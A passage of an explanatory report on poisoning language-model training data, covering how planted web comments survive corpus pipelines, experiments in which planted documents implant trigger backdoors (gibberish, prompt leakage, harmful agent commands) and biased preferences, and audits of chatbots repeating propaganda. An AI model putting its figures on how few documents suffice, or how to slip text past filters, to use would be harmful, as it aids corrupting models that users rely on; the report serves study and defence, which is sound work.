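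Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 percent share of Dolma 3. The comparison is rough, because the first number is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of documents in the corpus. Counting tokens instead would also make planted comments look much less important, because a comment adds only a few dozen words to someone else's page, while a Wikipedia article fills its whole document.

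The filters removed most of the pages, but apparently not because of the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for pages with planted comments, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the test comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate. Both results suggest that whether a page passes depends mostly on the content surrounding the comment. A filter that scores whole documents is unlikely to reject a good article because of one short comment below it.

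### Why advertisements did not get through

Advertisements also let outsiders put text on pages they do not own, but Graf and colleagues found that this text is very unlikely to reach a corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. Almost 93 percent were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. Advertising networks fill these slots with a script that runs when someone opens the page, but Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

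The researchers then opened 10,000 pages in an automated browser that runs scripts. About 76 percent of the slots now held a separate embedded frame, whose contents do not become part of the main page's text. Another 5.6 percent contained text within the page. The text the researchers inspected consisted of suggested links from Google and stray computer code, and none of it came from an advertiser.

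These results cover only advertisements that networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and presents much like its own work. A crawler can save these articles as ordinary text.

### How far to trust the estimate for comments

Graf and colleagues did not post on any live site because doing so could have harmed the sites and their users. They confirmed on their own test installation that a crawler could save a posted comment, but they did not measure how often real sites reject comments through spam filters or moderation. They detected a comment system on 3.4 percent of pages, so that figure probably overstates the share of pages where a stranger's comment would appear and stay.

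In a separate count from the same study, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 percent, had forms that accepted comments without an account. If those pages passed the later stages at the same rate as the others, counting them alone would reduce the estimate from 0.13 to about 0.03 percent. This is a more cautious figure for sites with no barrier to commenting, and the true share could be higher because people can create accounts.

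The estimate also applies to a single pipeline, built mainly for English. Its language filter removed about 60 percent of the pages that reached it. A multilingual corpus might keep those pages, which could raise the estimate to about 0.33 percent if the other filters worked equally well in every language. Combined with the adjustment for accounts, this produces a roughly tenfold range, which doesn't include the added uncertainty about developers whose crawlers and filters are not public.

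Accounting for the simulation's other omissions would probably lower the result. The simulation started with pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so it assumed that the crawler would return after the comment appeared. It tested the removal of duplicate documents, but not the Olmo pipeline's later removal of repeated passages. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text, a step the simulation did not include. People already use tools against crawlers, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) takes the more direct approach of tracing those tools' output into a real corpus.

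### Protecting comment sections

Graf and colleagues proposed defences for both corpus developers and website owners but tested none of them. The most direct defence is to treat comments separately during text extraction, either by removing them or by giving them their own quality filter. The estimate is the product of the rates at each stage, so lowering any one rate lowers the estimate in proportion. If a better extraction program removed nine out of ten comments, the 71.9 percent in the table would fall to about 7.2 percent and the estimate would fall from 0.13 to 0.013 percent.

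Removing all comments would also discard useful explanations and discussions. Filtering comments separately from articles would keep more of these, but the program would first have to detect where the comments begin on sites with very different layouts.

Developers could instead give less weight to pages that accept comments from people without accounts. This is simpler, because they only need to detect that a page allows such comments. But it would penalise a carefully written blog for its comment settings, even if nobody had ever misused them.

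A third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag pages with new comments. Most new comments are genuine, so a flagged page would still need a closer check, such as whether similar text appeared on many unrelated sites at about the same time. Developers would have to compare the copies before deduplication, which can remove the earlier versions that show what changed.

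Website owners can require accounts, limit how quickly people post and use moderation tools that look for repetitive comments. They already have reason to, since spam annoys their readers. WordPress, a common program for running websites, is used on 85 percent of the pages with comments, so safer default settings in WordPress could protect many sites. The hardest sites to protect are probably abandoned blogs that still accept comments, because nobody is left to change the settings or remove what strangers post.

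## Judging how much planted text changes a model

The effect of planted text on a model may depend on the text's share of the training corpus or on the number of planted documents. A larger corpus protects the model only if the share matters, because the same documents then make up less of it. Experiments suggest that the number matters more than the share for one simple kind of backdoor, but the evidence is less clear for false beliefs and harmful actions.

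The two quantities are linked:

share = number of planted documents × average length in tokens / tokens in the corpus

An experiment can therefore separate them only by changing the size of the corpus or the length of the documents.

### Results at a fixed share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were planted text. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample conversations, and then through preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. They planted four behaviours, each in separate models.

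| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in gibberish | Yes | Up to 100 percent of answers |
| Repeating the text of the prompt, which may be private | Yes | More leakage than from clean models, above 1 billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase |
| Preferring one product, or a false answer to a factual comparison | No | Consistent bias towards the planted answer |

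Three of the four effects therefore survived post-training. Without the trigger, the gibberish models wrote as fluently as clean ones.

The failure of the third behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the trigger still changed those models' answers, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest the models may have had too little training to answer a harmful request coherently. A more capable model might behave differently.

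The fourth behaviour is the closest to ordinary misinformation, because it could affect anyone who asks about the subject. The planted conversations covered 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. After post-training, one 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California. The planted 0.1 percent of the corpus covered many comparisons, so each one took up a much smaller share.

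Even so, 0.1 percent of this corpus is 100 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that the figure is realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the original OLMo corpus. They calculate that altering 6.5 percent of Wikipedia would poison 0.27 percent of that corpus. But nobody could alter that much of Wikipedia in practice, and Wikipedia is a far smaller part of newer corpora. The experiment shows how poisoning 0.1 percent of a corpus affects a model, but not that anyone could poison that much.

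The researchers tried lower shares only for gibberish. At 0.01 percent the effect was about as strong as at 0.1 percent, and at 0.001 percent it was still clear. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a tenth of the share also meant a tenth of the planted text, and we can't tell from these results whether the share or the amount mattered.

### Results at a fixed number of documents

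Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training larger models on larger corpora. Their models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that many tokens, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

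The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each corpus and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured it by the rise in perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise above 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

Planting 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The effect was similar across sizes even though the share differed by a factor of about 22.

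This result fits the earlier one better than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect when planted text made up as little as 0.001 percent of their corpus, or a million tokens. That is more than twice the text in the 250 documents, so both studies found the effect with roughly similar amounts of text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second harmless behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model on data in which planted examples made up 0.1 to 5 percent. Whether the model learned the behaviour depended mainly on how many planted examples it was trained on. Even for this one behaviour, the number needed was only nearly constant. It rose when many of the examples fell into the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn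 the behaviour.

The pattern also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned an existing chatbot to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. The number of planted examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. But this attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which someone who only publishes web pages does not have.

Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the planted examples had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. The finding that 250 documents can implant a simple backdoor therefore does not show whether a finished chatbot would still act on it.

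### A harmful action needs more than gibberish does

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Planted documents made up 0.1 percent of the corpus and linked a trigger to a harmful command. Post-training used only clean data and included supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks correctly.

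The table shows the results after all three steps for a trigger that looks like ordinary text. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Parameters | Harmful command in a single attempt (%) | Harmful command at least once in 32 attempts (%) | Lowest and highest run, 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9 | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 |
| 4 billion | 50.9 | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 |

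The researchers emphasise the 32-attempt figure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. The single-attempt figure is a better guide to how often any one task would go wrong. Both figures rose with model size, although the smaller models' results varied greatly between runs.

These models almost never gave the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by restricting what the agent may do or asking a person to approve risky actions. Such checks do not require finding the backdoor first.

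The same share of planted text had very different effects depending on the trigger and the style of document. With an unusual string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 10.5 percent of prompts. With the ordinary-looking trigger but a different style of planted document, it did so for 3.2 percent. Knowing that 0.1 percent of a corpus is poisoned is therefore little help in judging the harm unless the behaviour and the kind of text are also known.

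The number of documents was no better a guide. In single training runs, 250 documents produced no harmful commands at any of the three sizes. With 50,000 documents and the unusual trigger, the models gave the command at least once in 32 attempts for the following shares of prompts:

| Parameters | Tokens in corpus (billions) | Planted share (%) | Prompts with a harmful command (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
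| 0.6 billion | 15 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 40 | 0.025 | 20.8 |
| 4 billion | 100 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The three results are not similar, as they should be if only the number of documents mattered, and they don't fall steadily from top to bottom, as they should if only the share mattered. This may be due to chance, since three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at the full 0.1 percent gave results from 3.8 to 20.0 percent.

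The zero for 250 documents does not contradict Souly and colleagues' findings. Documents in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much text. The agent also had to produce an exact command after extensive clean training. Comparing such studies requires checking the length of the documents, the behaviour tested and the stage of training at which the researchers tested it.

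### A preference without a trigger

After their study of comment sections, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on about 40 tokens per parameter, planting short passages that favoured one company over a rival. They measured how often each model preferred the chosen company, averaged over three pairs of companies.

When planted text made up 0.001 percent of tokens, the largest model's preference moved from 52.5 percent in a clean model to 63.7 percent, a shift of 11.2 percentage points. The smallest model's preference moved by only 3.0 points at the same share. The largest model's corpus was 20 times the size of the smallest's, so it also contained 20 times as much planted text. The larger shift could come from that extra text, from larger models being easier to influence, or from both.

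The results at other shares help distinguish between these explanations. Some pairs of models were trained on similar amounts of planted text, calculated by multiplying each share by the size of the corpus, even though the share differed tenfold.

| Planted tokens, approximate | Smaller model and share | Shift (points) | Larger model and share | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
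| 0.5–0.6 million | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5–6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

In three of the four rows the shifts are within two points of each other, which suggests that the amount of planted text mattered more than its share, but in the second row the model with the higher share shifted by nearly five points more. The bottom two rows are weaker evidence, because the shifts seem to level off at about 20 points whatever the dose. The comparison also does not rule out the possibility that larger models learn more from each passage and that the extra clean text roughly cancels this out by diluting the planted text.

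Most of the shift disappeared after instruction tuning on clean conversations. In the largest model, planted text at 0.001 percent left a shift of 2.3 points, from 51.3 to 53.6 percent. Ten times as much planted text left a shift of 3.3 points, and a hundred times as much left 2.6. With so few test passages, differences this small may be noise.

Part of the decline may come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested the pretrained models in the same format as the planted passages, but tested the tuned models in a chatbot's conversation format. A preference could remain in the model but appear less often in the new format. Similarly, models trained on false capitals gave the false answer mainly when the question resembled the training text.

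Larger models lost more of the planted preference during tuning. At the 0.1 percent share, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The harmful command showed the opposite pattern, with the strongest effect in the largest model. Post-training may affect the two differently because clean conversations often compare products or companies but are unlikely to contain the rare trigger, so the model has little chance to learn to ignore it.

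This does not explain why the planted preferences in Zhang and colleagues' experiment survived post-training. That experiment used mostly larger models and different post-training conversations, and it added preference optimisation. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters.

### Why contrary evidence could matter

A simple calculation shows why a trigger and a false belief might respond differently to a larger corpus. Suppose that a model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus exactly. After a given phrase or question, the probability of the planted continuation is

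p(planted) = planted examples / (planted examples + contrary examples)

If a trigger appears in 250 planted documents and nowhere else in the training data, the probability that the planted continuation follows it is 250/250, or 100 percent. Adding billions of clean documents doesn't change that probability, because none of them contains the trigger.

Suppose that 250 planted documents state a false date for a battle and 250 others state the true one. The probability of the false date is 50 percent. If the corpus grows to 20 times its size, and the true statements grow with it to 5,000 while the planted documents stay at 250, the probability falls to 250/5,250, or about 5 percent.

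On this account, the effect of planted documents depends on their number for a rare trigger, but on their share of the text about the same subject for a belief. A false claim about an obscure subject would work more like a trigger, because a larger corpus may add no true statements about that subject.

In the gibberish experiment, 100 planted documents were too few to teach a model a new trigger, although the formula implies that even one would be enough. A model needs repeated exposure to learn a pattern. The formula also fits the preference experiment poorly. Companies such as Boeing and Airbus appear often in ordinary text, so extra clean text should have diluted the planted passages, but in most of the matched pairs it barely did, possibly because ordinary text seldom compares the two companies directly. This experiment is also a poor test of what happens to false facts, because a preference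 has no true answer for clean text to support.

### A mathematical model of dilution

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how poisoned text affects a model's general quality. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, not a backdoor or a false belief. In language models that they trained themselves, the damage roughly followed a power law,

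damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

where the exponent *a* was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. To explain this, they analysed a much simpler system that has to estimate many separate quantities from examples, some of them poisoned.

The case of a single quantity shows how dilution works. If every example has equal weight and one poisoned example is off by an amount *d*, then with *n* clean examples the estimate is off by

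error = *d* / (*n* + 1)

The error is *d* with no clean examples, half of *d* with one, and a hundredth of *d* with 99. A single poisoned example can therefore ruin an estimate based on little other data, but it hardly affects one based on a lot.

Across the whole system, this leads to two different exponents. They depend on *q*, which is higher when extreme values are rarer in the clean data:

- Where clean examples are scarce, *a* = *q* / (*q* + 2).
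- Where clean examples are plentiful, *a* = 2 − 2/*q*.

For *q* = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth where data are scarce, but to a hundredth where data are plentiful. Small amounts of poison therefore remain more harmful where data are scarce. When *q* is below about 1.24, the reverse is true.

The theory supports the general idea that contrary evidence dilutes poisoned text. A rare trigger resembles a quantity with no clean examples, and a well-known fact resembles one with many. This is only an analogy, because the theory contains no triggers. It also expresses damage in terms of the poisoned share, so it does not predict that a constant number of documents will be enough. Halder and colleagues describe the link between their simplified system and language model training as a hypothesis.

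### Medical misinformation

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study in *Nature Medicine*, tested a more realistic case, in which false statements compete with a large amount of accurate text. It used The Pile, a public training corpus that includes biomedical papers from PubMed. According to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent.

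The poisoned share was 0.001 percent, the same as in the preference experiment and about six times the lowest share at which gibberish backdoors worked. Yet the effect was modest, as one would expect if accurate medical text competes with the false articles. The comparison is rough because increases in harmful medical statements and in gibberish can't be measured on the same scale.

According to the study's supplement, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical concepts in The Pile, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. If contrary evidence protects a model, the same number of false articles should do more harm when they are about a rarely mentioned drug than when they are about a common condition. Researchers could test this more directly by planting equal amounts of text about each.

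A small average effect can still matter in medicine, where one false statement may lead to a harmful decision. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so someone choosing a model by those scores would not have noticed the change.

The researchers also developed a way to check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The review reports that the check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers, and that 81.3 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. Because it checks what a model writes, it can catch errors from poisoning, ordinary web misinformation or guesswork. But it does not remove the false information from the model, and it cannot check claims that the database does not cover.

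### Whether fabricated pages make poisoning easier

A corpus that already contains many fabricated pages might be easier to poison, but none of the studies described here tests this. They all compare clean and poisoned versions of a corpus without varying how much ordinary fabricated text it contains.

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with toxic replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. The models' toxicity rose much more in response to that dialect than to standard American English. Poisoning may have amplified a bias the models already had, or the models may have learned to associate the dialect with toxic replies, because all the planted prompts were written in it. The experiment tested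 poisoning during instruction tuning, not pretraining.

The calculation above suggests that any effect would depend on the subject of the pages. Fabricated pages that repeat the planted claim would add to its support, and copied spam that displaces accurate pages would reduce the contrary evidence. Fabricated casino reviews would probably make no difference to what a model believes about vaccines. Fabricated pages also should not make much difference to a backdoor if they do not contain its trigger.

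Researchers could test this with four versions of a corpus. Two would keep the fabricated pages on a subject, and two would replace them with the same amount of genuine text. One corpus in each pair would also contain a fixed set of planted documents. The quantity of interest is

extra effect = (shift caused by planting, with fabricated pages) − (shift caused by planting, without them)

If planting text moved a model's preference by 12 points in a corpus with fabricated pages and by 7 points in a corpus without them, the fabricated pages would have added 5 points to the effect of planting. Comparing only the two models trained on planted text would not isolate this difference, because the fabricated pages might have changed the model's answers even without planting.

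### What is unknown about frontier models

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Leading developers train much larger models on trillions of tokens. The nearly constant number of documents is well supported across a roughly fortyfold range of corpus sizes, but extending it to a frontier model is an extrapolation. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable to the harmful command, since its success rose with model size in their experiments, but they could not afford to test this.

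Most of the behaviours were also simple or harmless. Researchers often choose gibberish and language switching because they can measure both during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. The harmful command was more serious, but it was still a fixed piece of text. None of these studies tested whether a planted behaviour that adapts to the situation would be as easy to learn or as hard to remove.

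Post-training is probably the largest gap. Graf and colleagues used one clean post-training stage, Zhang and colleagues two, and Hu and colleagues three, while Souly and colleagues tested their pretrained models without any. Frontier developers do not publish their full procedures. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality text, and its effect on planted behaviour is unknown. The extra stage might weaken a backdoor by adding clean training, or strengthen a false belief if a planted document received a high quality score.

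All of these experiments also put the planted text directly into the training data. If text planted on the web were unlikely to end up there, the risk would be lower, even if a model learned readily from the text that did.

Developers could measure the effect in their own models. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in large training runs, in several known amounts, and testing which remain at the end. If developers varied both the number of documents and the amount of contrary text, they could find out whether results from small models hold at full scale and after their own post-training.

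## Telling what a model was trained on from what it has just looked up

In the experiments on planted text, researchers train a model on a known corpus and then test it. Outsiders auditing a commercial chatbot don't know what it was trained on, so they ask it questions and count the answers that repeat a false claim or cite a suspect site. If the chatbot can search the web, they cannot tell from these counts whether a claim came from training or from retrieval.

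### The claim that the Pravda network feeds models

The best-known case is Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of pro-Kremlin sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a European language model, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024. They mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Riddle reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found that the sites had almost no real visitors or followers. The group concluded that they exist mainly to get propaganda into AI systems, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

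The lack of readers is consistent with that explanation, but it is also consistent with a cheap operation that publishes in bulk to impress its funders. Better evidence that some propagandists aim to influence AI comes from John Mark Dougan, an American working in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quoted Dougan's talk and reported an audit by their employer, NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. The audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated false narratives from the network 33 percent of the time. According to UNITED24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots*, NewsGuard tested each chatbot on 15 false narratives, using three styles of question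 for each, which produced 450 answers. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claim as disinformation in 48.2 percent of answers, and another 18.2 percent were inconclusive.

The audit needed a baseline, because chatbots also repeat false claims that have nothing to do with Pravda. Another NewsGuard audit offers a rough one. DW reports that NewsGuard tested ten false claims, not all of them pro-Russian, in seven languages, and that chatbots confirmed the falsehood in just over a quarter of 2,100 answers. The audits differ too much to subtract one rate from the other, but they suggest that much of the 33 percent could have occurred without Pravda. Pravda also copies most of its material, so a chatbot could have found the same claims on the original sites.

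Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network had infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data". Others turned this into a claim about training that the chatbots' answers in the audit cannot establish. For example, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the same audit and adds that major chatbots' training data include the network's content.

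### Missing coverage as an explanation

A data void is a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate search results. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that data voids explain most citations of Pravda. If only Pravda sites have covered an obscure claim, a chatbot that searches for it will find those sites, whether or not anyone was trying to influence chatbots.

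An audit on 22 April 2025 put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site, and almost all of these came from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the link to support the falsehood. How often the chatbots cited these sites depended heavily on the type of prompt.

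| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda-linked stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

This supports the data void account of citations, although the contrast rests on only three broad prompts and is less secure than the total of 416 answers might suggest. It is weaker evidence about training. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations across all types of prompt, but a claim learned in training should also be strongest where the corpus has little true text to contradict it. False claims from training and from search would therefore both appear mainly on obscure subjects.

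They could not rule out that the chatbots had made up some answers, but thought it unlikely because they saw no invented web addresses and several chatbots gave false answers to the same prompts. Either shared search results or shared training data would explain that agreement.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. Someone who invents an event creates a data void, because nobody else has reason to write about it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda works this way, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

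### Measurements from 2026

The largest recent audit is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. It analysed 18,263 answers that Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews gave to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the Russian-language answers, 34.6 percent cited sources that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8 percent of English answers and 4.0 percent of Latvian ones.

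The Pravda network supplied only 1 percent of the hostile citations, while openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the rest. The rate of hostile citations did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources. The flat rate is evidence against a special push before the vote, but it would also be flat if a network published at the same pace all year. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9 percent of Russian-language answers cited hostile sources, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the use of Russian and some of it from Latvia's own Russian-language media.

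Data voids do not easily explain these results, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. However, a topic may be well covered in Latvian but poorly covered by independent media in Russian. The answers were generally factual, and the problem was mostly that the assistants cited state media without identifying it as such.

Different answers in different languages do not prove that search is responsible, either. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on Russian disinformation. A model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted it least when prompted in Russian, while one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. They found that the training text, the languages it covered and the format of the prompt mattered more than the model's national orientation.

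For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose data voids, asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media do not cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70 percent of them. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, while Mistral did so in 20 percent of its.

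One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. A single answer from each model would not have reliably shown how either responds to the question.

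In July the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 narratives taken from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes the foundation as a fake human rights organisation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the models' 3,000 answers supported or amplified the foundation's claims. Another 31 percent used the narratives without naming their source, and 52 percent rebutted them.

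### Why the rates cannot be compared

In an earlier audit, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was slightly over 10 percent for neutral questions and about 25 percent for manipulative ones, according to the Odessa Journal. The overall rate therefore depends on how many of the questions were manipulative.

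| Audit | Questions | What counts | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False narratives from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33 |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda claims, both broad and obscure | Supporting the claim | 5 |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine, from neutral to manipulative | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | About 18 |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election, in Russian | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6 |
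| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17 |
| GDI | Claims chosen because reliable coverage was missing | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71 |

The figures of 33 and 34.6 percent are similar but measure different things. One counts false claims, and the other counts sources, which often appear in accurate answers. GDI's rate would be much lower under a stricter definition. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 percent and Claude in 28 percent. That is about 34 percent of all 128 answers for Mistral and 20 percent for Claude.

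Some audits report the share of chatbots that linked to a given kind of source at least once, which will usually be higher than the share of answers that did. For Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), journalists asked five chatbots four questions each, and four of the five linked to Kremlin-funded or Kremlin-aligned sources in at least one answer.

The choice of grader also affects the result. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of Russian propaganda narratives, then tested language models on the same task. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Smaller models labelled too many pages as supportive because they mistook discussion of a narrative for endorsement. An audit graded by such a model could count a debunking article as propaganda.

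Counting citations avoids some of this. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) counted citations of state-aligned media, giving the lack of a universal standard for bias as a reason. But someone still has to decide which sources to count, and *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) notes that existing credibility ratings may reflect regional or cultural biases.

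### Evidence from training data

To show that a model has trained on propaganda, researchers have to examine the corpus or test the model without search. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab did both in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It found roughly 40,000 pages from Pravda's English-language site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Developers may still filter such pages out, as Bergmanis and colleagues did with Pravda domains before training TildeOpen.

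The lab then gave the opening sentence of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained Meta model without post-training, and checked whether it would continue them word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 captures of its pages.

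DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result is good evidence that the model trained on that article or a copy of it, but it doesn't show that the model would state the claim as true. The test was impossible for Pravda because the model's training text ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared.

The failure to reproduce Reliable Russian News does not rule out its presence in the training data, because a model can be trained on an ordinary article without being able to recite it. Bergmanis and colleagues ran a similar test on TildeOpen, giving it the first half of each of 965 documents they knew were in its training data. Only 51 continuations overlapped substantially with the original, and 42 of those were code, mathematics or paired translations.

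In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of evidence about Chinese state media. They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long passages with articles the state had scripted or selected. They found more than 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent. Only 12 percent of these documents came from known government or news domains, so a search by domain name would have missed most of them.

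They then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as high a share as for common phrases in the corpus. The common phrases serve as a baseline because a model can complete a cliché without having memorised any particular source.

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on scripted news, on unscripted state news about similar events, or on other Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of documents had weaker effects, so training on Chinese text or Chinese news does not fully explain the result.

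The researchers also found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. They say that no single test is decisive, but that influence through training data best explains the combined results. The influence need not be deliberate. Chinese officials were writing for newspaper readers, and models may have learned from the same text because so much of it was freely available.

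### Invented material as a tracer

A claim that appears in only one place is easier to trace than a common propaganda narrative. The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, published a "sovereignty index" with many unusual scores. If a model without search reproduced many of them, it had probably trained on them. The scholarship the institute copied would not work for this test, because a model could have learned it from the original journals.

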